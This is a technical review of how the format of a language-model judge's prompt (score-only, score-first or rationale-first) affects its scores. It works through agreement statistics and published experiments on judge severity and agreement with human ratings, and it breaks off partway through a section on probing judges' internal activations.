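# Score-Only and Rationale-First Prompts for Language-Model Judges: Effects on Scores and Their Reliability

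## How a language model is asked for a score, and how the score is checked

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate a piece of text, usually the output of another model. It returns a verdict, often a number on a short scale. People turned to judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because no simple program can mark an open-ended answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) treats human evaluation as the gold standard for preferences. Developers now also use judges' verdicts as rewards when they train other models, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this use.

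In 2023, researchers began to ask how the output format affects a judge's scores. Some early methods restricted the judge to printing a number, and others left the form of the answer open. The methods also used different tasks, so nobody could isolate the format's effect by comparing them.

### One summary, four prompts

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its judging method with a football story. The article reports that Paul Merson has restarted a row with Andros Townsend, a Tottenham midfielder, after Townsend came on with only seven minutes left of a 0–0 draw with Burnley. The summary reads well enough, but it wrongly says that Merson was the one who came on with seven minutes left. Suppose a judge has to rate the summary's factual consistency, meaning how far the article supports what the summary states, from 1 to 5.

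The rating prompt has four parts: a description of the task, a definition of the criterion, the article and summary, and a closing line that asks for the rating. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) keeps the first three fixed and varies the last.

| Format | How the prompt ends | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY):", then the name of the criterion | 2 |
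| Unrestricted answer | A plain question: how consistent is the summary with the source, on a scale of 1 to 5? | I would give this summary a 2. |
| Score-first | An instruction to start with "Rating:" and explain on the next line, after "Rationale:" | Rating: 2. Rationale: Townsend came on, not Merson. |
| Rationale-first | An instruction to start with "Analysis:", keep it concise, and give the number on the next line, after "Rating:" | Analysis: Townsend came on, not Merson, so the central fact is wrong. Rating: 2. |

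The four replies are invented, and they all contain a 2 only to keep the table neutral on whether the format changes the score, which has to be tested empirically.

The labels vary by paper. Chiang and Lee use "free text" for the unrestricted answer, "rate-explain" for score-first and "analyze-rate" for rationale-first. Zhang and colleagues use "Verdict Only", "Verdict+Critique" and "Critique+Verdict". The rationale (also called a critique or feedback) is always the judge's written analysis of the text it is scoring.

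Researchers can instruct a judge to give only a number, or they can end the prompt at the point where the score belongs. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a rationale-first template that asks for detailed feedback and then an integer from 1 to 5. For their direct-scoring variant, they add the result marker to the end of the prompt themselves, which leaves the judge no room for feedback before the score.

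### What "chain-of-thought" refers to

A chain of thought is, roughly, a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before giving an answer. Researchers who study language-model judges use the term for several different things, so a statement like "chain-of-thought improved the scores" means little unless the reader knows which one they tested.

In G-Eval, "chain of thought" means a checklist. The model is given the task description, the criterion and the heading "Evaluation Steps:", and writes a numbered list. For coherence, the steps are: read the article and find its main topic and key points; check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order; assign a score from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues call this "auto chain-of-thoughts", but "evaluation steps" is a better term. The model writes the steps from the task and criterion alone, without seeing a summary, and the same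 steps are used for every summary, so they contain nothing about Merson or Townsend. Because the G-Eval prompt ends with an instruction to give only scores, G-Eval is a score-only method despite the term "chain-of-thoughts".

Yamauchi and colleagues, by contrast, use "CoT" to mean a rationale, which is feedback on the response written before its score. Zheng and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt, meant for maths and reasoning questions, adds a step before the rationale. It instructs the judge to solve the question independently and then compare the candidate answers with its own solution.

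The term also covers the internal reasoning of models trained to reason. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* refers to an "internal chain of thought" that users see only in summarised form. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, the model generates between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before its response, and the customer pays for them but cannot read them. An effort setting, which on some models runs from "none" to "xhigh", controls how much the model reasons. "Reasoning mode" is a convenient name for having this reasoning switched on.

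A score-only prompt restricts only the visible answer, so a judge in reasoning mode may write a long analysis of the summary before printing its score. Users cannot always prevent this. On four Claude models (Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5 and 5.1), a request to disable thinking returns an error, according to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Adaptive thinking*. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude decides on each request whether to think and for how long, and that both the effort setting and the wording of the prompt affect this decision. At a low effort setting, a judge given the same score-only prompt for a batch of summaries could therefore use hidden reasoning for some scores and not for others.

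Researchers who want comparable judges therefore have to control the reasoning setting. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, suppressed the reasoning channel in the seven of their 21 judges that had one and make no claim about how those models behave with it on.

### How the number comes out

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a single digit is normally one token. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software then picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text.

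Only words before the score can therefore influence it. Chiang and Lee note that if a model given a score-first prompt is stopped right after the number, its output looks just like score-only output. The explanation comes too late to change the score, but the request for an explanation can still influence it because the request is in the prompt, before the score.

A judge's score distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 5 at the position where the score is due. For the football summary, a score-only judge might assign 0.1 to a score of 1, 0.5 to 2, 0.3 to 3 and 0.1 to 4. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives a 2. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it gives a 3 in about three runs out of ten.

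Temperature controls how random the sampling is. In effect, a temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, while 0.5 raises the probability of the score 2 in this example from 0.5 to about 0.69. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, which is why "temperature 0" is shorthand for greedy decoding. Greedy decoding should return the same score on every run, but hosted models don't always do this, so consistency is still worth checking. Norman and colleagues run every judge at temperature 0 and still repeat each item three to five times in their consistency tests, with response caching disabled.

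A single digit throws away most of the distribution. One way to keep more of it is to weight each score by its probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Here that gives 0.1×1 + 0.5×2 + 0.3×3 + 0.1×4 = 2.4. G-Eval computes its scores this way. When a provider does not expose the probabilities, one can sample several scores and average them. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available at the time, drawing 20 samples per item. Chiang and Lee also drew 20. Yamauchi and colleagues drew five and tried the mean, the median and a majority vote.

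With a rationale-first prompt, each sampled run writes its own rationale, and the probabilities at the score position depend on what that rationale contains. One call therefore gives the score distribution for only one rationale, and seeing how the distribution varies across rationales takes several calls. Reasoning mode can also remove some of the controls. For example, AWS's *Extended thinking* lists changes to temperature as incompatible with Claude's thinking.

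### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

In pointwise judging, the judge rates the football summary on its own. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two summaries of the same article, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues describe both methods and, in their default prompts for each, ask the judge for a short explanation before the verdict.

They also note that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scores avoid this growth but may miss small differences between good answers, and they are more likely to change if someone replaces the judge model.

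Pairwise prompts also present the two answers in an order, which should not affect the verdict. A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect repeatability, meaning that it gives the same score or choice when the same prompt runs again. But it changes its verdict when the two answers are swapped, so it has very poor consistency, which is how well verdicts fit together when order, wording or task form changes in ways that should make no difference. Test-retest figures measure only repeatability, so they would not reveal this problem.

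Much of the published evidence on judges, including everything Norman and colleagues measured, concerns choices between two answers. Such choices don't show how high a judge's scores are or how much they vary, so findings about them may not carry over to numeric scores.

### Measures of agreement

To check a judge, researchers collect human ratings of the same items and compute how closely the judge's scores match them. They can use several statistics, which measure different things.

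Pearson's correlation, $r$, asks whether the judge's scores rise and fall in a straight line with the human ones:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is unaffected by any constant difference in level or scale. Kendall's $\tau$ depends only on order. It is the number of pairs of items that the judge and humans rank the same way ($C$) minus the number they rank in opposite ways ($D$), divided by the total number of pairs. Ties are common on short scales, and the usual version (tau-b) adjusts the denominator for them. Spearman's $\rho$, also common, is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks.

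A correlation also depends on which items go into it. SummEval, a standard test set, has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. Researchers can correlate all 1,600 pairs of ratings at once, or correlate the 16 pairs for each article and average the 100 results. Chiang and Lee use the first method for Pearson and the second for Kendall, so the Pearson and Kendall columns in the same table measure agreement over different sets of summaries.

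Exact agreement is the share of items on which judge and human give the identical rating. It is easy to grasp and easy to inflate. If people give 80% of answers a 4, a judge that prints 4 regardless of what it reads scores 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side uses each rating. The judge that always prints 4 gets a kappa of zero.

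Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. That is fine for pairwise verdicts, which are just categories, but harsh for scores. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the human rates $i$ and the judge rates $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect if their ratings were unrelated.

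Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled together. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and for numeric scores the disagreement is again usually the squared difference. The meaning of a reported alpha depends on what the raters are. Yamauchi and colleagues apply it to five scores sampled from the same judge, so their alpha measures the judge's repeatability, not its agreement with humans. Zhang and colleagues measure repeatability more directly, by calling the judge five times on each item and averaging the agreement over the ten possible pairs of calls.

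### Five answers

Suppose people rate five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and a judge rates them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 on every run.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson's $r$, judge against humans | 1.00 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ (tau-b), judge against humans | 1.00 |
| Exact agreement with humans | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.73 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, judge against humans | 0.72 |
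| Krippendorff's alpha, judge against its own reruns | 1.00 |

The correlations are perfect because the judge adds one point to every rating. Kappa is negative because 16% of the ratings would be expected to match by chance (0.2×0.2 for a rating of 2, the same for 3, and 0.4×0.2 for 4), and none did. The weighted measures fall in between because the average squared gap is 1, compared with 3.72 expected by chance for weighted kappa and 3.58 for alpha, which pools the ratings differently.

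This judge is perfectly reliable when measured by correlation or repeatability, but it is wrong every time when measured by exact agreement. Calling a judge "reliable" is therefore useful only if the report also names the measure.

Which measure matters depends on the judge's job. This judge ranks the five answers as well as people do, but as a filter that passes anything rated 4 or above, it would pass three answers where people would pass two. The discrepancy comes from the judge's severity, which is how far its scores fall below the human scores on average. Here the severity is minus one, so the judge is lenient. Subtracting one point from every score would raise exact agreement from 0% to 100%, but only someone who already had the human ratings would know to do this.

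## How the order of score and reasons changes the score itself

The same model can score the same text more harshly when it writes its reasons before the score than when it writes them after. A language model computes each token from everything that precedes it, so reasons written first can affect the score.

### What the score can depend on

Write $x$ for the item (say, the football article and its summary) and $q$ for the wording of the prompt. Under a score-only prompt, the judge draws its score $s$ from

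$$P(s \mid q_{\text{only}}, x)$$

A score-first prompt works in nearly the same way as a score-only prompt. The judge draws the score from $P(s \mid q_{\text{first}}, x)$ and then draws an explanation $e$ from $P(e \mid q_{\text{first}}, x, s)$. Any difference between score-only and score-first scores must therefore come from the wording of the prompt, which in the score-first case includes a request to explain.

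A rationale-first prompt reverses the two draws:

$$r \sim P(r \mid q_{\text{reasons}}, x), \qquad s \sim P(s \mid q_{\text{reasons}}, x, r)$$

Over many runs, the judge's scores follow the average over all the rationales it might write:

$$P(s \mid q_{\text{reasons}}, x) = \sum_r P(r \mid q_{\text{reasons}}, x)\, P(s \mid q_{\text{reasons}}, x, r)$$

Nothing forces this average to equal the score-only distribution. The score-only judge in the football example had a mean score of 2.4. Suppose that nine rationales in ten mention that Townsend, not Merson, came on late, and that the mean score after such a rationale is 1.6. The tenth praises the fluent prose, misses the error and leads to a mean of 4. The overall mean is then 0.9×1.6 + 0.1×4 = 1.84, so the judge has become harsher by more than half a point. (These numbers are invented, and other numbers would make it more lenient.)

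Whether the new score is better depends on what the rationale adds. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) states that an explanation can improve a rating if it holds information about the correct rating that is missing from both the training ratings and the model's prior knowledge. In that paper, a second model, which may have more or different expertise, writes the explanation. A judge that writes its own rationale can draw only on the prompt, the item, its weights and some sampling noise. Writing the rationale can still help, because the judge can work through a comparison that it could not complete while producing a single digit. But the judge can also write down a mistake and then score accordingly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique may anchor a weaker judge's verdict in this way.

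The order of score and reasons is easy to overlook when the judge returns JSON, a text format made of named fields. The program that reads the JSON usually ignores field order, but the model writes the fields one after another. An essay-scoring prompt in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) therefore puts the fields for observed evidence and rationale before the score field, and includes the reason for this order.

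The order of the instructions matters less than the order of the output. In *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the score-first and rationale-first prompts both include the instruction to formulate a rationale and then assign a score. They differ only in the output format and the matching examples. With the score-first format, a model without hidden reasoning can write its rationale only after it has given the score.

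Two kinds of model complicate this account. When a model is in reasoning mode, even a score-only answer can depend on a hidden rationale. Diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right, so their output order may not reflect the order in which they reach an answer. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) therefore tests them with both reasoning-first and answer-first prompts.

### Twenty-five sets of flawed dialogues

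Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, measured the effect on four OpenAI models from 2023. They took dialogues that Park and colleagues had generated with language models and grouped them by hand into 25 sets of four to six. Every set had at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction between dialogues. The judge rated each set as a whole from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems).

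The prompt contained the dialogues, a task description, five special rules and an output instruction. One rule required the judge to prioritize the number of issues over their impact. Another required it to weight aspects with significant issues more heavily and not let averaging hide them.

Only the output instruction varied. It asked for a score alone, a score followed by reasons, or reasons followed by a score, and it described the JSON either with a filled-in example (containing a score of 5) or with a template. That makes six instructions. With ten trials for each instruction, model and dialogue set, the experiment produced 6,000 scores. These are the means for five of the eight combinations of model and JSON style:

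| Model | JSON style | Score-only | Score-first | Rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | Template | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Example | 4.51 | 5.49 | 7.66 |
| gpt-4-0613 | Template | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| gpt-4-1106 | Template | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |
| gpt-4-1106 | Example | 8.18 | 7.55 | 7.39 |

For gpt-4-0613, asking for an explanation after the score raised the score by only 0.13 points. Moving the explanation before the score added another 2.08. Chen and colleagues report that the judge gave similar reasons in both orders, listing much the same problems after a score of 3 as before a score of 5. They conjecture that the score rose because the model could draw on the reasons it had already written, as one would expect from the conditioning formulas.

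The newer gpt-4-1106 is the exception. Putting the reasons first lowered its mean score by about 0.15 points in both JSON styles. The JSON style itself had a larger effect. The score-only mean was 8.18 with the example and 6.74 with the template, a gap of 1.44 points. The 5 in the example can't have pulled the scores towards itself, because the example moved them further from 5. Asking for reasons after the score raised this model's mean in one style and lowered it in the other.

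The special rules also seem to affect the scores. Chen and colleagues ran 50 trials per configuration, with and without the rules. Without them, most scores fell and the differences between the output instructions shrank. The rules may widen those differences because a judge told to count issues makes more use of a written list of them. But the comparison used only one set of dialogues and did not test the counting rule separately from the other four.

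Chen and colleagues describe the rationale-first evaluations as more comprehensive, but their data show only that the scores are sensitive to order. They collected no human ratings, so it is unclear whether 3.26 or 5.34 is closer to the score people would give. The experiment also had no problem-free dialogues, so it can't distinguish a judge that notices more real faults from one that finds more fault with everything. The higher score is therefore not necessarily more accurate, even though every set was known to have problems.

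### Later tests of field order

Direct tests on newer models are scarce, and the closest one uses true-or-false verdicts. Zhang and colleagues asked two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, whether a medical or scientific answer met a single rubric criterion. Under their default prompt, the judge returns a JSON object with an explanation field followed by a verdict field. Their verdict-first version reverses the two. For the verdict-only version, they told the judge to leave the explanation field empty, so that the output structure stayed the same.

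The majority vote of three stronger models served as the correct label. Verdict-first judges recognised more of the cases that deserved a favourable verdict than explanation-first judges did, and fewer of those that deserved an unfavourable one, so they were more lenient. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that writing the reasons first made three of their four models harsher. Neither experiment tests whether this happens because a request for reasons leads models to look for faults.

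Sun and colleagues provide a test with numeric scores. Their judges rated user satisfaction in conversations with a chatbot from 1 to 5, and experts had rated the same conversations. For Qwen2.5-14B, the results were:

| Format | Krippendorff's alpha | Pearson's $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 0.565 | 0.582 |
| Score-first | 0.564 | 0.577 |
| Rationale-first | 0.245 | 0.476 |

Alpha and Pearson's $r$ are nearly equal when two raters' scores have the same mean and spread, and alpha falls below $r$ when either differs. The two measures are almost equal with the score-only and score-first prompts, but alpha is about half of $r$ with the rationale-first prompt. If the spreads were equal, a gap that large would imply that the judge's mean differed from the experts' by nearly 0.9 of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.2 for the score-only prompt. Most of the agreement lost with the rationale-first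 prompt is due to differences in mean or spread, which a correlation doesn't measure. The coefficients alone don't show whether the mean, the spread or both changed, or in which direction.

The same change of format had no comparable effect on the other two judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-Max. Their alpha stayed within 0.025 of $r$ in all three formats. A large effect of order in one model is therefore weak evidence about other models, even in the same family.

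In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026), GPT-4.1 classified texts using category definitions that appeared only in the description of the output format. Adding a free-text reasoning field before the label raised its accuracy from 77.1% to 97.9%. This shows that an earlier field can strongly affect a later one, but the task had correct answers, unlike quality rating, and the experiment did not test placing the reasoning after the label.

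Findings conflict on which order produces scores that agree more closely with human judgments. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports closer agreement with score-first prompts, while *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found it with analysis-first prompts.

### Why a change of level matters

Suppose a developer discards every dialogue set that gpt-4-0613 rates 5 or higher. Based on the mean scores from Chen and colleagues' template prompts, the developer would keep the average set under the score-only prompt (3.13) but discard it under the rationale-first prompt (5.34). If the developer scored one chatbot with the score-only prompt and its successor with the rationale-first prompt, the successor would look about two points worse even if its dialogues were no different.

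The developer would not detect either problem by checking the correlation with human ratings. A prompt that shifts every score by the same amount leaves that correlation unchanged, as when the judge added one point to each of the five answers.

An experiment on role prompts shows that a prompt can shift the level of a judge's scores with little effect on their ranking, so a developer who checks only the correlation with human scores can miss the shift. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models mark 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5, first with a neutral prompt and then with one that cast the judge as strict. The strict role lowered the mean score from 3.345 to 2.733, against a human mean of 3.486. Spearman's correlation with the human scores barely changed, from 0.504 to 0.499, but the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance from the human score,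 rose from 0.644 to 0.973.

Song and colleagues changed the judge's role but not the order of its output, so their result doesn't show whether writing reasons makes a judge strict. It does show that a prompt can change severity almost independently of ranking. This can also happen when the judge writes no reasons. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, studied models that return only a score. Changes to the rating scale, such as offering three or seven levels instead of the original four or five, shifted the scores but often preserved the rankings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that longer, more detailed prompts made judges stricter. A rationale-first prompt is often longer than the score-only prompt it replaces, so researchers comparing the two formats need to keep the rest of the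 wording fixed before they attribute a difference in scores to the order.

### How far apart judges are under one format

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports the largest measurement of severity, or how harshly a judge scores. In this preregistered audit, 12 models from four providers scored 2,377 student essays three times each, except that one model did not score the English essays. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five competencies.

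On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human reference. The harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it, making a spread of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. The human reference is imperfect because it comes from essay-correction websites that do not document their raters, but the gap between two judges does not depend on it. Two trained raters marked each of the English essays, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33%.

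The correlations show almost none of the differences in the judges' average scores. All 12 judges had a Pearson correlation with the ENEM reference between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, but their average scores were 149 points apart.

These differences cannot be attributed to the order of score and reasons, because Sunkavalli did not vary it. Every judge returned compact JSON with a limit of 100 tokens, which Sunkavalli acknowledges rules out rationale-first scoring. In a side test, the judges gave one overall score instead of five sub-scores. Some judges became more severe and others less, by as much as 0.79 of a standard deviation, so the answer format can affect scores even when the prompt doesn't ask for reasons.

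Chen and colleagues' change of order moved gpt-4-0613's scores by 2.08 points on a scale with a range of nine, or 23% of the range. In Sunkavalli's audit, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges is 22%. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but for at least one judge, changing the order of score and reasons had about as large an effect as changing the model.

Differences of this size change which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM essays, 56% of all essays passed on the human reference score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Repeating the scoring doesn't help, because the average of several harsh scores is still harsh. Sunkavalli estimated the judge's mean offset from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it. This reduced the share wrongly failed to 10%, but 16% of essays now wrongly passed, so about a quarter were still misclassified.

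A single correction may not be enough, partly because severity can vary with the quality of the essay. On ENEM, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. This pattern, called scale compression, is probably in part an artefact of errors in the human scores. The essays with the highest human scores include many that the human rater happened to overrate, so any second rater would tend to score them lower.

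Sunkavalli checked for this with the English essays by sorting them with one person's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other person's. Compression remained on two of the four essay sets, was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth. A developer therefore can't assume either way whether a judge compresses the scale.

When a judge's scores are compressed into too narrow a range, adding a constant to every score leaves the strongest essays too low and the weakest too high. A correction that varies along the scale should do better, but it needs more human ratings to estimate. With 100 human-scored ENEM essays, subtracting the mean offset reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160. A linear correction reduced it to 154, but the difference between the two methods is too small to separate from noise. The most flexible method, which matches the judge's whole distribution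 of scores to the human one, overfitted and reduced the error only to 178. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) finds that judges tend to rate search relevance too high, so those scores need a correction in the opposite direction.

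## Whether asking for reasons brings scores closer to human ratings

In 2023, asking gpt-3.5-turbo for reasons brought its scores closer to human ratings on every criterion that Chiang and Lee tested. The scores improved even when the reasons came after the score, which is hard to explain. In later tests on other judges, asking for reasons helped on some datasets and hurt on others, so the 2023 result does not hold in general.

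### G-Eval, a score-only baseline

A G-Eval judge reads a list of evaluation steps and outputs only a score. The method then averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Liu and colleagues added this weighting for two reasons. One digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominated, so the scores hardly varied. Models also returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which left many summaries tied.

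Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the method and measured the average Spearman correlation with human ratings on SummEval:

| Variant | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.514 | 0.401 |
| Without evaluation steps | 0.500 | not tested |
| Without probability weighting | 0.502 | 0.346 |
| Simple request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | not tested |

For GPT-4, the steps and the weighting each added less than 0.02. The weighting also lowered GPT-4's Kendall's $\tau$ from 0.446 to 0.418. Weighting breaks ties, and a judge can then rank the previously tied pairs wrongly.

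Every variant was score-only, so these results provide no evidence about the effect of asking for rationales. The dialogue prompt includes a step asking for a brief explanation of the rating, but it still ends with "scores ONLY".

Researchers still use the weighting. For example, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to GPT-4o's scores from 0 to 100.

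### Four prompt endings with gpt-3.5-turbo

Chiang and Lee tested the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo on SummEval and on Topical-Chat, a set of 360 replies to conversations in which each reply is supposed to use a given fact. For each item and criterion, they sampled 20 scores at temperature 1 and averaged them. These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings:

| Criterion | Score-only with evaluation steps | Score-only | Unrestricted | Score-first | Rationale-first |
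|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SummEval** | | | | | |
| Coherence | 0.450 | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Consistency | 0.370 | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Fluency | 0.319 | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Relevance | 0.403 | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| **Topical-Chat** | | | | | |
| Naturalness | 0.393 | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Coherence | 0.468 | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
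| Engagingness | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Groundedness | 0.311 | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

Both formats that ask for reasons brought scores closer to human ratings than the score-only prompt did on all eight criteria, though the gains on Topical-Chat coherence were only 0.03 to 0.04. Chiang and Lee concluded that users should always ask ChatGPT to explain or analyse when it rates. They found no clear advantage to putting either the score or the reasons first, and suggested averaging scores from both orders.

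Evaluation steps had a weaker and less consistent effect. On SummEval, they raised the correlation with human ratings for three criteria and lowered it for fluency. On Topical-Chat, they changed three correlations by 0.025 or less and lowered the fourth, for groundedness. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, since the generated steps often only paraphrase the criterion and the instructions.

Relevance is the only criterion on which the unrestricted prompt did worse than the score-only prompt, possibly because of how the question is worded. The coherence question is about how well the sentences fit together, while the relevance question combines two yes-or-no questions, whether the summary is relevant and whether it contains only the important information, but requires an answer on a five-point scale. The unrestricted prompt therefore differs from the score-only prompt in more than letting the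 model write freely.

The largest gain in the table, on groundedness, is doubtful. Chiang and Lee also published a second set of Topical-Chat results, for which they computed Pearson's $r$ within each dialogue and averaged the values. Every row differs between the two sets except rationale-first, whose four correlations are identical to three decimal places, so one set almost certainly contains a copied row. Within dialogues, the correlation on groundedness is 0.666 for score-only and 0.771 for score-first. If the rationale-first correlation of 0.725 was also computed within dialogues, the gain over score-only is about 0.06, not 0.37. The SummEval results are safer evidence because they show no such duplication between formats.

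G-Eval's published fluency prompt used a scale of 1 to 3 and its own criteria, while the human raters had used a scale of 1 to 5 and different criteria. Chiang and Lee noticed by accident that the correlation between rationale-first scores and human ratings dropped significantly with this prompt. They think a judge that analyses first follows the written criteria more closely, which helps only if the human raters followed the same ones.

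### Other temperatures and added instructions

Chiang and Lee repeated the SummEval test at lower temperatures and with extra text at the start of the prompt. One addition described a helpful, polite and honest assistant, and the other told the model to act as a careful, professional human evaluator. For coherence, the correlations were:

| Condition | Score-only with evaluation steps | Score-first | Rationale-first |
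|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.450 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.394 | 0.526 | 0.605 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.356 | 0.548 | 0.589 |
| Helpful-assistant text | 0.325 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| Human-evaluator text | 0.308 | 0.526 | 0.589 |

Both formats with reasons still had higher correlations with human ratings than the score-only format in every condition and on all four criteria, and their correlations varied less. (The score-first results for the human-evaluator text match those for temperature 0.7 on all four criteria, so they may be another copying mistake.) The baseline included evaluation steps, which had raised the score-only correlation for coherence, so the comparison does not favour the formats with reasons on that criterion.

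These tests show that the result was fairly robust for this model, but other models may behave differently. Chiang and Lee tried one open model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, but dropped it because it could not follow the rating instructions well, and they tested no others.

### Why a late explanation could help

Averaged over the four SummEval criteria, the correlation with human ratings was 0.35 for score-only, 0.43 for unrestricted, 0.50 for score-first and 0.52 for rationale-first. Score-first achieved about 85% of rationale-first's gain over score-only, even though the model gave its score before explaining it. The unrestricted prompt achieved about half of that gain, with replies that were mostly bare numbers. In both formats, only the wording of the prompt can have raised the correlation.

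Chiang and Lee conjecture that a model told to explain its rating tends to give one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to the human ones are easier to explain. The conjecture doesn't cover the unrestricted prompt, which asked for no explanation. On consistency and fluency, that prompt did at least as well as score-first, so asking for an explanation didn't help on those criteria.

A simpler explanation is that the "scores ONLY" ending lowered agreement with human ratings. Perhaps it led gpt-3.5-turbo to treat the task as filling in a form, and any more natural ending would have avoided the problem. This fits the unrestricted results better than the conjecture does, but it doesn't easily explain why score-first beat the unrestricted prompt by almost 0.1 on coherence.

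The temperature tests suggest that score-first's advantage doesn't come from a wider spread of sampled scores. A wider spread could help because the scores are averaged over 20 samples. If a score-only prompt puts nearly all the probability on one digit, most samples will be identical and their average will carry little information. A score-first prompt might spread the probability more widely and so make the average more informative. At a temperature of 0.3, however, a digit that was twice as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely, so most of the spread disappears. Score-first should then have lost much of its advantage, but its correlation for coherence barely changed, from 0.557 to 0.548.

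Some fairly cheap experiments could separate these readings:

- Delete the words "scores ONLY" and leave the rest of the prompt alone. If the restriction did the damage, the correlation should rise to about the level of the other formats.
- Ask for the score and then for some unrelated text, such as a list of the people named in the article. If this helps as much as asking for an explanation, the need to defend the score is not the cause.
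- Make the judge print each score from 1 to 5 in turn and explain it, and record how probable the model finds each explanation. Chiang and Lee's conjecture predicts that score-first prompts shift the judge towards the scores with the most probable explanations.

It would also be worth checking that the effect exists in current models before putting much effort into explaining it. In the test by Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B showed little effect, doing about equally well with score-only and score-first prompts.

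### What a printed score leaves out

A score-only judge may process a summary well but turn the result into an inaccurate score. If so, a better-worded prompt could bring the score closer to human ratings without any written reasoning, which would explain the score-first result.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found evidence of such a gap in two newer models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Both models scored SummEval summaries with G-Eval-style prompts. The researchers recorded each model's internal activations at the last position before the score and picked out a few dozen features that fired more often on good summaries or on bad ones. They then trained a probe, a simple regression model, to predict expert ratings from those features, using 1,280 summaries for training and the other 320 for testing.

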